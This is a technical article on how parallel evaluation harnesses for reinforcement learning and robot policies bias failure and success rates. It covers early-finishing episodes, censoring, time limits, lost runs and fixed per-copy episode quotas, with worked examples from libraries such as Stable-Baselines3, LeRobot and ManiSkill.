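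Opening the window late and counting everything that finishes inside it, as the border survey does, avoids the bias once the copies are out of sync. How long that takes varies widely. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how the mix of simulated states changed over time in three robot tasks. The mix settled after about two average episode lengths for a hopping robot and about 24 for a humanoid, but never settled for the HalfCheetah robot, where it kept cycling. In the running example, each failure shifts a copy by only ten steps, so the copies need more than ten thousand steps to spread out evenly.

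### The renewal-reward theorem

A window that opens at step 0 also gives the right answer eventually, and the renewal-reward theorem explains why. Attach to each episode a number R, called its reward, which can be any quantity of interest. Let X be the episode's length. If the pairs (R, X) are independent from one episode to the next, all have the same distribution and have finite means, then

total reward after T steps / T → E[R]/E[X] as T grows.

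The convergence holds with probability one. R may depend on X, which is essential here because failures and successes differ in length.

If R is 1 for an episode that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the theorem implies that the number of failures per step approaches p/μ, where p is the true failure rate and μ is the mean episode length. If R is 1 for every episode, the number of finished episodes per step approaches 1/μ. The number of failures divided by the number of finished episodes therefore approaches p.

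The inspection paradox also supplies a quantity that the previous section's formula for the bias left open, namely D, the number of running episodes that will end in failure. Late in a long run, the N running episodes are a length-biased sample, so a share pL_F/μ of them will fail, where L_F is the average length of a failure. The surplus of failures among the finished episodes, pN − D, then settles at

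N·p(1 − L_F/μ).

Dividing this surplus by the number of finished episodes, about NT/μ, gives p(μ − L_F)/T, which equals the long-window formula. With 1,000 copies of the running example, D is 11 and the surplus is 89 failures.

The theorem requires that all episodes have the same distribution and that their mean length is finite. An evaluation breaks the first condition if the policy is still learning or the harness moves on to harder levels during the run. For the second, Huang gives the example of balancing a pole with no time limit, where a perfect policy might never end its first episode.

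### Three failure rates for one policy

So far the aim has been to estimate the share of episodes that fail, but an evaluator can also count by steps. The running example then has three correct but different failure rates.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes fail | p | If the robot attempts the task once, how likely is it to fail? |
| 1.1% of steps lie in failing episodes | p × L_F/μ = 0.1 × 10/91 | If someone picks a random step from the log, how likely is its episode to end in failure? |
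| 1.1 failures per 1,000 steps | 1,000 × p/μ = 1,000 × 0.1/91 | How often does something go wrong while the robot keeps working? |

The digits 1.1 appear twice only because each failing episode lasts ten steps. At 1.1 failures per 1,000 steps, failing episodes account for 11 of every 1,000 steps, or 1.1%.

The share of steps is useful to know when training a warning system on logged data. If each step is labeled by whether its episode later failed, just over 1% of the training examples will be positive. The share of steps is a poor measure of safety, though, because a policy can lower it by failing sooner.

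Failures per step are close to the cost rate used in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a task while limiting the harm it does. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise. The cost rate is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. If the running example has a cost of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, its long-run cost rate is 0.0011.

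The cost rate suits training, where the policy keeps changing and the concern is how much damage the agent does while it learns. It also includes costs from episodes that have not finished. But its meaning depends on how the environment assigns costs. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step it touches a wall, the cost rate measures the share of time in contact, and one scrape of 50 steps counts as much as 50 one-step collisions.

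Per-episode and per-step rates can rank policies differently. The next table compares the running example with a policy that fails later and one that finishes the task faster.

| Policy | Episodes that fail | Steps in failing episodes | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 10, succeeds at step 100 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Fails at step 90, succeeds at step 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
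| Fails at step 10, succeeds at step 50 | 8% | 1.7% | 1.7 |

The policy that succeeds at step 50 fails less often per attempt than the original but more often per step. If a warehouse needs 1,000 deliveries, the faster policy has 80 expected failures instead of 100. If the robot works a fixed shift, the faster policy causes over 50% more failures, but it also attempts almost twice as many deliveries. An operator might prefer either one, depending on what a failure costs and what a delivery is worth.

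Counting by steps does not remove the problem of short runs. In the running example, 1,000 copies running for 50 steps each produce 111 failures in 50,000 steps, or 2.2 per 1,000 steps, which is twice the long-run rate. The rate is high because every copy has just started from a reset and this policy fails only near the beginning of an episode. By step 1,000, the measured rate is within about 1% of its long-run value.

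An evaluator can convert a per-step rate to a per-episode rate. Huang proves that the average total per episode equals the long-run average per step multiplied by the mean episode length. In the running example, 0.0011 failures per step times 91 steps gives 10%. But the mean length has to come from a fair sample of episodes. If the evaluator estimates it by dividing total steps by the number of finished episodes, the steps cancel and the result is failures divided by finished episodes, which is the pooled failure rate with its original bias.

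## Time limits, unfinished episodes and lost runs

Some episodes stop before the task reaches a clear outcome. The harness may stop while they are still running, a time limit may cut them off, or the computer running them may crash. The evaluator then has to decide how to count these episodes, and the easiest choice is to leave them out.

### Dropping unfinished episodes

Leaving out unfinished episodes creates a survivorship effect, because whether an episode finishes is often related to whether it succeeds.

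In Gymnasium's Humanoid task, a robot that stays upright always reaches the time limit. An evaluator who dropped every episode that reached the limit would keep only the falls and report a failure rate of 100% for any robot that ever fell. In object manipulation, the same practice can remove every failure. The robot agent in *DynaHarness* succeeded in 8,462 of 10,030 episodes (84.4%) of the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. All of its failures ran out of steps, so dropping the episodes that reached the limit would raise its success rate to 100%.

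Nobody is likely to believe either of those figures. With the fixed-window and first-to-finish rules, the error is harder to notice, because they drop only the episodes still running when the harness stops, and the resulting figure looks plausible.

Evaluators can bound the failure rate by assuming that the unfinished episodes all succeed or all fail. In the running example, where 10% of episodes fail at step 10 and the rest succeed at step 100, a window of 150 steps leaves 222 failures, 1,000 successes and 1,000 episodes still running. The failure rate is 10% if all the running episodes succeed and 55% if they all fail. The lower figure is correct because practically every running episode is already past step 10, when this policy fails. An evaluator who didn't know that could only report the range.

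### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long it takes for something to happen, treats an episode that was still running when observation stopped as right-censored. Its outcome is unknown, but it lasted at least as many steps as were observed. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) describes the common mistake of treating the moment of censoring as the moment of the event, which makes survival times look too short.

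The Kaplan–Meier estimate, published in 1958, uses each episode for as long as it was under observation. Length counts from the episode's own reset, not from the start of the run. At every length t where some episode ended, the analyst counts n(t), the episodes observed to be still running just before t, and d(t), the number that ended at t. The ratio d(t)/n(t) estimates the chance of ending at that length, given that the episode got that far. The estimated share of episodes that last beyond t is

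S(t) = the product of (1 − d(u)/n(u)) over all lengths u up to t.

A censored episode counts towards n until observation stops, and then leaves the calculation without counting as an end.

### Failure and success as competing ends

This estimate handles one kind of ending, but an episode can end in failure or in success, and either one rules out the other. Statisticians call these competing risks. The estimated share of episodes that fail by length t is

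the sum of S(just before u) × d_F(u)/n(u) over all lengths u up to t,

where d_F counts only the failures and S still falls with every end of either kind. The same sum with successes gives the share that succeed.

Suppose 100 robots try to walk to a goal, and 40 of the episodes are lost when a server shuts down at step 50.

| Length | Running just before | What happens | Estimated share ending here | Failed so far | Succeeded so far |
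|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 fall | 100% × 10/100 = 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 | 90 | 30 reach the goal | 90% × 30/90 = 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 60 | the server loses 40 | none | 10% | 30% |
| 60 | 20 | 10 fall | 60% × 10/20 = 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 80 | 10 | 10 reach the goal | 30% × 10/10 = 30% | 40% | 60% |

The estimated failure rate is 40%. Dropping the lost episodes would give 20 failures out of 60, or 33%. Each of the 20 robots still walking after the shutdown counts as three, itself and two of the lost ones, so each later fall counts three times. The estimate is therefore less certain than a sample of 100 suggests, since those 20 robots account for 60% of the weighted total.

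The ordinary Kaplan–Meier formula overstates the share of falls when successes are treated as censored. It gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, which estimates the share of falls in a hypothetical task where robots that reach the goal have to keep walking and can still fall. Applying the same formula to successes, with falls treated as censored, gives 100%, so the two shares add up to 155%.

The competing-risks calculation also corrects the fixed-window result from the running example, where the pooled failure rate at T = 150 was 18.2%. The harness had started 2,222 episodes and recorded nearly all of them through step 10, where 222 (10%) failed. Every episode recorded through step 100 succeeded. The same log therefore gives the correct rates of 10% failure and 90% success, if the harness saved the length of every episode, including those still running.

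With T = 99, the calculation classifies 10% of episodes as failed and leaves the other 90% undecided, because no method can determine what happens after the window ends.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies censoring to tests of real robots that move objects from one bin to another, measuring the time to each successful placement. It treats a timeout as censored and keeps an episode with no successful placement in the data as one censored observation. An unrecoverable failure, such as an item lost outside the workspace, gets an infinite placement time, so the success curve levels off below 100%, and the gap between the curve and 100% is the rate of such failures.

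If all censoring happens at one shared time limit, this method agrees with the competing-risks estimate up to that limit. The two can differ when episodes drop out earlier. In the table's example, this method gives a failure rate of 47% instead of 40%. It keeps the robots that fell at step 20 in the count of those still waiting to succeed, so it spreads the loss at step 50 partly over them, even though that loss could no longer affect them.

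### When stopping is related to the outcome

All these estimates assume that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to what would have happened next. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* formally states this condition as independence between survival time and censoring time, given the situation and action. A fixed window satisfies it when episodes are independent, because the window closes at a set time and an episode's start depends only on the earlier episodes in the same copy.

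Human operators usually break this condition, because they stop a robot when it looks about to do damage. Arkhangelskiy classifies an attempt that triggers a safety stop as an unrecoverable failure, not as censored. Treating the stops as censored would assume that the stopped robots would otherwise have done as well as those nobody needed to stop. Among the tested models, SmolVLA would gain the most from that assumption, because safety stops ended 18.6% of its episodes, compared with 2.0% of ACT's.

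### The time limit is part of the measurement

Whether a truncated episode is censored depends on the question. An episode that reaches step 1,000 with the robot still upright fully answers whether the robot falls within 1,000 steps, but it is censored if the question is whether the robot would ever fall. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agents that reach a 20-step horizon without the event under study as censored. It also estimates the hazard, the chance that the event happens at a given step if it hasn't happened yet.

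A constant hazard shows how much the limit matters. Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step. The share of episodes that fail within L steps is

1 − 0.999^L,

which is 9.5% for 100 steps, 18.1% for 200 and 63.2% for 1,000. The robot is the same in all three cases. A robot with half the hazard, tested for 200 steps, would also score 9.5%, so two papers could report equal failure rates for robots that differ by a factor of two.

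An analyst can convert between limits with this formula only if the hazard is constant. In the running example every failure comes at step 10, so any limit of 10 steps or more gives a failure rate of 10%.

When success takes time, a longer time limit raises the success rate, by different amounts for different policies. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) further trained a robot policy on recordings of a person taking over after its mistakes, then tested it from ordinary starting states with limits of 1,200 steps and 1.1 times the average demonstration length.

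| Policy | Success within 1,200 steps | Success within 1.1 demonstration lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Trained on recoveries | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Trained on recoveries and demonstrations | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Mixing in demonstrations seems to prevent almost half of the damage from the extra training with the longer limit, but hardly any with the shorter one. Much of the difference comes from speed. The recovery data came from a person steering with a slow hand controller, and 59 of the 61 successes of the policy trained only on recoveries came after the shorter limit had passed. Li and colleagues had planned the shorter limit and chose the longer one, 1,200 steps, for this test after seeing some results. They report results for both limits, which shows that the conclusion depends on the choice.

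When success curves cross, the time limit can also determine which policy scores higher. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, a model called GR00T had the highest success rate at 30 seconds, 51% against 44% for ACT. But ACT was the model most likely to beat a human operator's time, because more of its successes came early. With about 35 episodes per object, the gap at 30 seconds was too small to be conclusive, though a statistical test comparing the whole curves did distinguish the two models.

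A time limit rewards speed even when speed is not the skill under test. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, each task had a limit of twice the average human time. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), played back its planned movements 1.3 times faster, partly to leave time for more recovery attempts.

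Allowing a retry within an episode can have the same effect as raising the step limit. In tests reported in *DynaHarness*, a rival system, PhyAgentOS, had 300 steps per attempt on tasks that normally allow 520. Letting it continue from where it had stopped raised its successes from 80 to 92 out of 100. Every recovered episode finished within 520 steps in total, so the extra time could explain the whole gain.

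Harness code can also contain a limit that nobody meant to study. The frozen final version of DynaHarness succeeded in 46.7% of 2,000 episodes of the standard LIBERO tasks. Of its 1,066 failures, 1,064 hit the control software's own cap of 600 decision cycles, which is separate from the benchmark's limit on simulated steps. On the longest tasks, 498 of 500 episodes ended this way. A version with settings adapted to these tasks scored 98.05%, so the 46.7% is almost useless as a measure of how well the robot can do the tasks.

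Average completion times also depend on the limit. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on robots that decide whether to wait for an obstacle or go around it, counts any episode longer than 3,600 seconds as 3,600 seconds in the average. This gives a restricted mean, the average time up to a stated limit. It is a legitimate measure, but doubling the timeout would double the time recorded for each robot that never arrives. The paper attributes one baseline's poor average to the long timeout.

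Evaluators can avoid committing to a time limit too early by running every episode with the longest limit of interest and saving the step at which it ended. Li and colleagues did this in their tests of recovery from failure, with runs of up to 1,800 steps that they also scored at 600 and 1,200. The scores at the shorter limits are valid as long as the policy's behaviour doesn't depend on the time remaining.

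### Step counters that start at random values

Some training code starts the copies' step counters at random values so that the copies don't all reset at the same time. In *GOTT*, episodes have a 60-step limit and the 4,096 copies start with counters from 0 to 59, so each training batch contains a mixture of approaching, touching and lifting.

If an evaluator leaves this setting on, it shortens the first episode of almost every copy. Each robot starts from a reset, but under a 100-step limit, a copy whose counter starts at 80 has only 20 steps to run. If the chance of failure is 0.001 at each step and the number of remaining steps r is spread evenly from 1 to 100, the average of 1 − 0.999^r gives a failure rate of 4.9%, about half the correct 9.5%.

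Late failures are undercounted the most. Of the two policies compared earlier, one fails in 10% of episodes at step 10 and the other fails in 12% at step 90. If episodes that reach the limit count as successes, the first policy's measured failure rate is 9.1%, because its failures are still recorded for 91 of the 100 possible counter values. The second policy's measured rate is 1.3%, because its failures are recorded for only 11 of those values.

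In manipulation the error goes the other way. The robot arm that picks up its object at step 50 in 60% of episodes now has enough time to do so in only 51% of copies, so its measured failure rate rises from 40% to 69%.

First-episode scoring avoids the bias towards short episodes, but this error affects every episode it scores. With a quota of five episodes per copy, the error shortens only the first of the five, and the 9.5% failure rate comes out at 8.6%. Setting all counters to zero before the first scored episode removes the problem.

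### A length requirement in the LeWorldModel test

An evaluator can also unintentionally select episodes by length through a rule meant for something else. LeWorldModel learns to predict how a scene will change, and a planner uses its predictions to choose actions. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce LeWorldModel's results in a simple environment where a point moves between two rooms joined by a door.

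The test places the agent in a state from one of 10,000 recorded episodes, and the agent must reach the state that the recording shows some number of frames later. The published configuration file sets the goal 25 frames ahead and allows 50 steps, but the paper's appendix sets it 100 frames ahead and allows 150.

The recordings are at most 101 frames long because the policy that produced them had a time limit. Only episodes that reached this limit can supply a goal exactly 100 frames ahead. Of the 6,056 that did, the original policy had solved only 91, or 1.5%. The 3,944 shorter episodes were all successes, because they ended when the agent reached the target. Excluding them turned a collection with a 40% success rate into one made almost entirely of failures, so most goals were places where an unsuccessful agent had run out of time.

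The released model reached 84.0% of goals under the 25-frame version and 14.0% under the 100-frame version, with 50 episodes each. Singh attributes the low score to the selection of episodes, but that probably isn't the whole cause. When Singh used the recorded targets and only episodes that the original policy had solved, the model still reached just 14.0%. Distance seems to matter too, since in a sample of 50 episodes the recorded targets were on average about three times as far away as the goals 25 frames ahead.

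The finding also depends on reading "100 frames" as an exact distance. The accompanying software describes it as a maximum, and on that reading all 10,000 episodes qualify. Singh spent a day ruling out five other explanations, then found the problem after looking at the episode lengths for one minute.

### Runs lost to crashes and dropped connections

In one round of tests, DynaHarness lost 88 of 800 episodes because a connection to the simulator was refused or dropped. Of the other 712, 541 succeeded and 171 failed. Counting the lost episodes as failures, as the paper does throughout, gives a success rate of 67.6%. Excluding them gives 76.0%. If every lost episode had succeeded, the rate would have been 78.6%.

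Excluding the lost episodes assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful here because failures take longer, which gives the connection more time to drop. In a later run of the system, failed episodes lasted about twice as long as successful ones in three of the four task groups, and 2.6 times as long in the fourth. If connections drop at a constant rate and failures last twice as long, the 712 surviving episodes imply a success rate of about 74%. If some episodes were instead lost because connections were refused at the start, those losses would not depend on episode length, and the rate could be closer to 76%.

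Lost runs distort a comparison more when they fall unevenly on the systems being compared. *DynaHarness* compares four versions of the agent on 800 new starting states each. One of the test machines was badly overloaded, and 187 of the final version's episodes were flagged for a connection fault or for hitting the cap on decision cycles. The researchers reran all the jobs for these four versions that had been assigned to that machine. The middle column of the table shows the original results without the flagged episodes.

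| Version | Flagged episodes count as failures | Flagged episodes excluded | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 23 | 60.9% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| Round 28 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Round 39 | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Final | 59.0% | 77.0% | 75.2% |

When the flagged episodes count as failures, the final version looks like the worst of the four, but after the rerun it is the best. Excluding those episodes also gives the correct order. The resulting success rate of 77.0% is slightly higher than the rerun's 75.2%, as expected if the flagged episodes were harder than average, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

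The researchers reran successes on the overloaded machine as well as failures. Rerunning only the failures would make the measured failure rate too low, because some failures could become successes by chance but no successes could become failures. If outcomes were independent from one run to the next, a true failure rate of 10% would be measured as 1%.

Retrying only the crashed episodes avoids that problem but can introduce another. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the harness loses 5% of episodes, for one of two reasons.

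| Why the harness loses 5% of episodes | Count them as failures | Exclude them, or retry from a new start until one finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts unrelated to the robot | 14.5% | 10% |
| Half of the robot's failures are collisions that crash the simulator | 10% | 5.3% |

Retrying from a new random start restores the sample size but has the same expected result as exclusion, because only episodes that didn't crash can count either way. Retrying from the same start at least keeps hard starting states in the sample. Larchenko and colleagues, who spread their evaluation over as many as 20 rented machines, reran episodes when the simulator crashed. The contest had ten fixed starting set-ups per task, so a rerun could use the same one. Even with the same start, if the robot's own behaviour causes the crash, a retry that finishes replaces a failure with a luckier attempt.

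A retry should also run under the same conditions as the original episode. For LIBERO-Plus, DynaHarness reran 242 lost episodes and no valid failures, but capped the last 47 at 2,400 decision cycles instead of 600. With 10,030 episodes in total, the higher cap could change the success rate by at most half a percentage point.

Counting lost runs as failures makes sense when the system under test may have caused the loss. In one of GOTT's experiments, the robot's planner sometimes found no usable grasp and never moved. Those trials counted as failures because finding a grasp was part of the planner's task. Li and colleagues count physics errors and failed restarts as failures in their recovery tests, so a policy can't improve its score by crashing the simulator. But this rule also counts runs lost to a faulty server, which can make a good policy look dangerous.

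Exclusion is safest when the evaluator decides what to exclude before running any policy. For their tests from ordinary starts, Li and colleagues checked 500 starting states in advance, without reference to any policy, and kept the same 437 for every policy they tested. The resulting rate describes only those 437 starts, but no policy's performance could influence the selection.

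## Counting a fixed number of episodes from each copy

A fixed quota removes the bias towards short episodes because the evaluator decides which episodes count before any of them has run.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below scores K episodes in N copies, numbered from 0 to N − 1. The sign `//` means division rounded down.

```
for each copy i:
    quota[i] = (K + i) // N
    finished[i] = 0
failures = 0
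reset all copies

while any copy has finished[i] < quota[i]:
    step all N copies once
    for each copy i whose episode just ended:
        if finished[i] < quota[i]:
            finished[i] += 1
            if the episode failed:
                failures += 1

report failures / K
```

When K equals N, every copy has a quota of one, so the procedure is first-episode scoring. The inner `if` excludes later episodes from the count.

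In the running example, 10% of episodes fail at step 10 and the rest succeed at step 100. First-episode scoring with 1,000 copies ends at step 100 with an average of 100 failures, which gives the correct 10%. With K = 500, half the copies have a quota of one and the rest have a quota of zero, so an average of 50 of the 500 episodes fail. The first-to-finish rule gives 22% for the same K and takes just as long, because its 500th episode also finishes at step 100.

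### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let F_ij be 1 if episode j of copy i fails and 0 if it succeeds. The harness reports

p̂ = (1/K) × the sum of F_ij over the K counted episodes.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If every F_ij has mean p, the true failure rate, then p̂ has mean Kp/K = p. Episode length doesn't enter the calculation. The argument rests on four conditions:

1. The evaluator fixes the list of counted episodes before the run, for example "episodes 1 to 5 of every copy".
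2. Every episode on the list runs to its end.
3. Every episode on the list starts from an independent draw from the reset distribution.
4. Nothing that happens in one copy affects another.

Fixing the number K is not enough. The first-to-finish rule fixes K too, but leaves the finishing order to determine which K episodes count.

Independence between copies matters less for the average than for the standard error. Suppose a harness gives all 1,000 copies the same random seed, and the policy and physics are deterministic. Every copy then plays the same episode, so the measured failure rate is either 0% or 100%. Over many seeds, these results average to the true rate of 10%, so the estimate is unbiased but nearly useless, because 1,000 copies provide only as much information as one.

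### Deciding the count after seeing results

Bias can return if the evaluator looks at the results before deciding how many episodes to run. Suppose 100 copies run one episode each, and the evaluator adds a second episode per copy only if more than 10 have failed, in case the result was bad luck. If the true failure rate is 10%, the pooled failure rate averages 9.4%, because the extra episodes dilute high first-round results but leave low ones unchanged.

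### Stopping before every episode has ended

The evaluation loop must not stop before the counted episodes finish. In EvoRL, a reinforcement learning library, the evaluation function runs for a set number of steps, called the rollout length. Users normally set this to the task's time limit, but they can set it lower, which leaves censored episodes at the end. For the policy that fails in 12% of episodes at step 90, a rollout of 80 steps contains no failures.

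Step counters that start at random values also break this condition, because they cut each copy's first episode short. If a task has no time limit, a good enough policy may never finish its quota.

### Starts that do not come from the reset distribution

Calling an environment's reset function does not always start a new game. In training on Atari video games, a common wrapper (code placed around an environment to change its behaviour) ends the episode whenever the player loses a life. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026), the next reset may then take a single step without an action instead of restarting the game. The new episode begins where the old one ended. An evaluator who wants whole games has to stop the wrapper from ending episodes when a life is lost.

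Starting states can also depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose an environment moves a robot to harder terrain after each success, and the robot fails in 10% of episodes on the original terrain and 20% on the harder one. If two episodes are counted from each copy, the second episodes fail 19% of the time, so the measured rate is 14.5%. Counting only the first episode from each copy still gives 10%, provided every copy starts the run on the original terrain.

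A subtler dependence arises when episodes in one copy share something that a reset leaves alone. ManiSkill has tasks with randomised object shapes, and its evaluation guide tells users to reconfigure every copy at each reset so that each episode gets a new shape. Without that setting, 64 copies with a quota of five would test 64 sets of objects rather than 320. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same copy and q is the quota, the variance of the measured failure rate grows by the factor

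1 + (q − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.3 and q = 5, the factor is 2.2, so 320 episodes give about as much information as 145 independent ones. At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.7. The average is still correct if the simulator chose the objects at random when it created the copies.

### Copies that affect one another

The rounding effects that Zhu and colleagues found when they changed the batch size are a mild form of interference between copies. Interference is stronger if the policy normalises its inputs by the average of the current batch, because each copy's action then depends on the observations in the other copies, including copies that have already met their quota.

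An evaluator can check for such effects by comparing a batched run with separate runs of the same episodes. He and Liu (2026) did this for their simulator in *ReForge*, a paper on choosing video quality for online streaming. They ran 50 copies with four episodes each, once together on a GPU and once as separate environments on a CPU. They repeated the comparison for four rule-based controllers on three sets of network recordings. In all 12 comparisons, each of the 200 episodes had the same score in both runs.

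The match was possible because the simulator computes each random number from the seed, the copy's number, the episode's number and the position in the video. An ordinary random number generator produces one long sequence, and a batched run would draw numbers from it in a different order from separate runs.

### How Stable-Baselines3 divides the episodes

In an early version of Stable-Baselines3, the evaluation function `evaluate_policy` worked with only one copy of the environment. It ran episodes in a loop until it had collected the requested number, `n_eval_episodes`. With one copy, this is a fixed quota, because episodes finish in the order they start. With many copies, the same loop would have counted whichever episodes finished first.

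By version 1.4.0 the function accepted many copies and divided the episodes among them in advance. A comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* reads "This static division of work is done to remove bias" and refers readers to issue 402 on the project's public tracker for the discussion.

Copy i gets a quota of

(n_eval_episodes + i) // n_envs,

where `n_envs` is the number of copies. If the episodes don't divide evenly, the last copies take one extra each. Ten episodes in four copies give quotas of 2, 2, 3 and 3. Ten episodes in 16 copies give the first six copies a quota of zero and the other ten a quota of one. The quotas always add up to the requested number, and they depend only on a copy's position.

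A copy that has met its quota keeps running until the others have met theirs. The policy still chooses actions for it, but the function no longer records anything from it. The function reports the average reward, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate has to count failures in a callback, which is the evaluator's own code that runs after each step. The callback skips copies that have met their quota, so its failure count follows the same rule.

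The function can also return the individual rewards and episode lengths, listed in the order in which the episodes finished. An evaluator who asks for 1,000 episodes and then keeps the first 100 entries is again counting the episodes that finished first. In the running example with 1,000 copies, nearly all of those entries would be failures.

Wrappers can change what counts as an episode. If an Atari wrapper signals an end at every lost life, a quota of five might cover five lives instead of five games. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this with another wrapper, Monitor, which records when the underlying game ends. The function counts only those ends if Monitor is present. Otherwise, it prints a warning and counts every end it receives.

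### How LeRobot masks later episodes

LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot learning library, applies first-episode scoring one batch at a time. In earlier releases, its evaluation script resets all the copies and runs them until every copy has finished an episode. Copies that finish sooner restart and produce extra data, so the script then finds each copy's first end flag and uses a mask to set later rewards and successes to zero.

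To get 100 episodes from 32 copies, the script runs four batches and discards the last 28 results in the list. This does not bias the measured failure rate, because the results are listed in the order of the copies, and a copy's position has nothing to do with how its episode went.

Starting every batch afresh also prevents a policy's memory of one episode from affecting the score of the next. Some robot policies plan several actions ahead and keep the unused ones in a queue. The script clears the policy's memory, including this queue, only at the start of each batch, so a copy's second episode could begin with actions planned for its first. The mask removes that second episode from the score.

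Unlike the final success rate, the one shown in the progress bar during a batch ignores the mask, so a copy that failed and then succeeded on its second attempt appears there as a success.

In an early version of LeRobot, the mask cut off everything after the step with the first end flag. The later script keeps one more step, apparently by mistake, since the aim given in its comment is to keep the step on which the episode ended. With same-step resets, the extra step adds the next episode's first reward to the total. The success rate changes only if that next episode succeeds on its first step.

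The later script reads the task's step limit but uses it only for the progress bar, so if one copy never raises an end flag, the whole batch keeps running. Hugging Face's *Adding a New Benchmark*, the guide for version 0.6.0, describes the limit as a cap on episode length, so newer releases should stop there.

If the harness stops at a cap, this kind of mask can erase successes from copies that have not finished an episode. The script locates the first end flag with `argmax`, which returns the position of the largest value in a row. In a row with no end flag, all the values are zero, so `argmax` returns the first position. The mask then keeps only the first two steps and erases any later success. Before applying the mask, a harness that stops at a cap should therefore mark the unfinished copies as ended on the last step.

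### Why ManiSkill runs every copy to the time limit

ManiSkill's recommended evaluation runs every copy to the time limit, so all episodes are equal in length. The sample code runs 64 copies for 400 steps and records results each time they reach the limit. With a 50-step limit, each copy contributes eight episodes. With a 150-step limit, each contributes two, and the harness discards the last 100 steps from every copy.

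The fixed window doesn't distort the failure rate there because it gives every copy the same quota of episodes. It would distort the rate if an evaluator reused the loop but let copies restart after a success or failure. The loop checks only for truncations, so it would miss every termination on a step when no copy was truncated.

Letting episodes continue changes what the evaluator measures. ManiSkill records success at any point (`success_once`) and on the final step (`success_at_end`), and it records failure in the same two ways (`fail_once` and `fail_at_end`). The table applies three of these measures to a robot that must walk to a goal within 100 steps, where a fall counts as a failure.

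| What the robot does | Result if the episode ends at the first success or fall | `success_once` | `success_at_end` | `fail_once` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at step 50 and stays | success | yes | yes | no |
| Reaches the goal at step 50, then wanders off | success | yes | no | no |
| Reaches the goal at step 50, falls at step 80 | success | yes | no | yes |
| Falls at step 30, gets up, reaches the goal at step 90 and stays | failure | yes | yes | yes |
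| Never falls and never arrives | failure | no | no | no |

None of these measures favours short episodes, but they can give different failure rates. The robot that falls and recovers counts as a success under `success_once`, which may be too generous for a safety test. The robot that wanders until time runs out counts as neither a success under `success_once` nor a failure under `fail_once`, so the two rates may not add up to 100%. A policy trained in episodes that end at the first success may do badly on `success_at_end`, because it was never trained to stay at the goal.

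### What the idle copies cost

A fixed quota wastes computation on unscored steps. In the running example, all copies run for 100 steps and the average first episode lasts 91, so 9% of the computation is wasted. For the robot arm that succeeds at step 50 in 60% of episodes and otherwise runs to step 100, the waste is 30%.

Rare long episodes require more computation. Suppose 99% of episodes last 50 steps, 1% last 1,000, and the evaluator wants 1,000 episodes. The episodes themselves total about 59,500 steps. The next table compares four ways to run them, using speeds that He and Liu measured for their streaming simulator. One GPU step took about 3.4 milliseconds for any number of copies up to 65,536, while a single CPU core simulated 172,000 steps per second in total. Neither measurement includes the policy's computation.

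| Arrangement | Steps until the last scored episode ends | Total steps across all copies | Time on the GPU | Time on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, one episode each | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 s | 5.8 s |
| 50 copies, quota of 20 | about 2,540 | 127,000 | 8.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 50 copies, 20 batches, waiting for the slowest copy in each | about 8,500 | 425,000 | 29 s | 2.5 s |
| 50 copies, shared queue of 1,000 episodes | at most 2,170 | at most 108,500 | at most 7.4 s | at most 0.6 s |

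On the GPU, first-episode scoring is the fastest even though 94% of its steps go unscored. Extra copies add almost no time there, and no arrangement can finish before its longest episode does. First-episode scoring is the slowest on the CPU core, because every unscored step adds to the run time.

With a shared queue, each copy that becomes free takes the next episode from a common list, and the harness runs every episode to its end. Slow copies run fewer episodes, but the estimate is still unbiased because the harness scores the first 1,000 episodes to start, and an episode's place in the starting order can't depend on its own outcome. The evaluator must not stop when the queue is empty, because the episodes still running then are disproportionately long.

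A large policy changes this calculation because choosing an action may take more compute than simulating the step. EvoRL turns auto-reset off during evaluation and stops stepping the simulator once every copy has finished, but it keeps calling the policy until it reaches the full rollout length.

### How ReForge chose 8,192 episodes

He and Liu give every copy a quota of two episodes. Their simulated video player downloads a video in short pieces and chooses a quality level for each one. An episode's score rises with picture quality and falls with stalls and abrupt changes in quality. Scores vary a great deal between episodes. One trained policy averaged about 1.67, with a standard deviation of 1.70.

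To find out how many episodes they needed, He and Liu evaluated that policy with ten seeds at each sample size. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of the ten average scores. The expected noise is 1.70 divided by the square root of the number of episodes, if the episodes are independent.

| Episodes | Copies × quota | Measured noise | Expected noise | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
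| 512 | 512 × 1 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.40 s |
| 1,024 | 1,024 × 1 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.38 s |
| 2,048 | 2,048 × 1 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.46 s |
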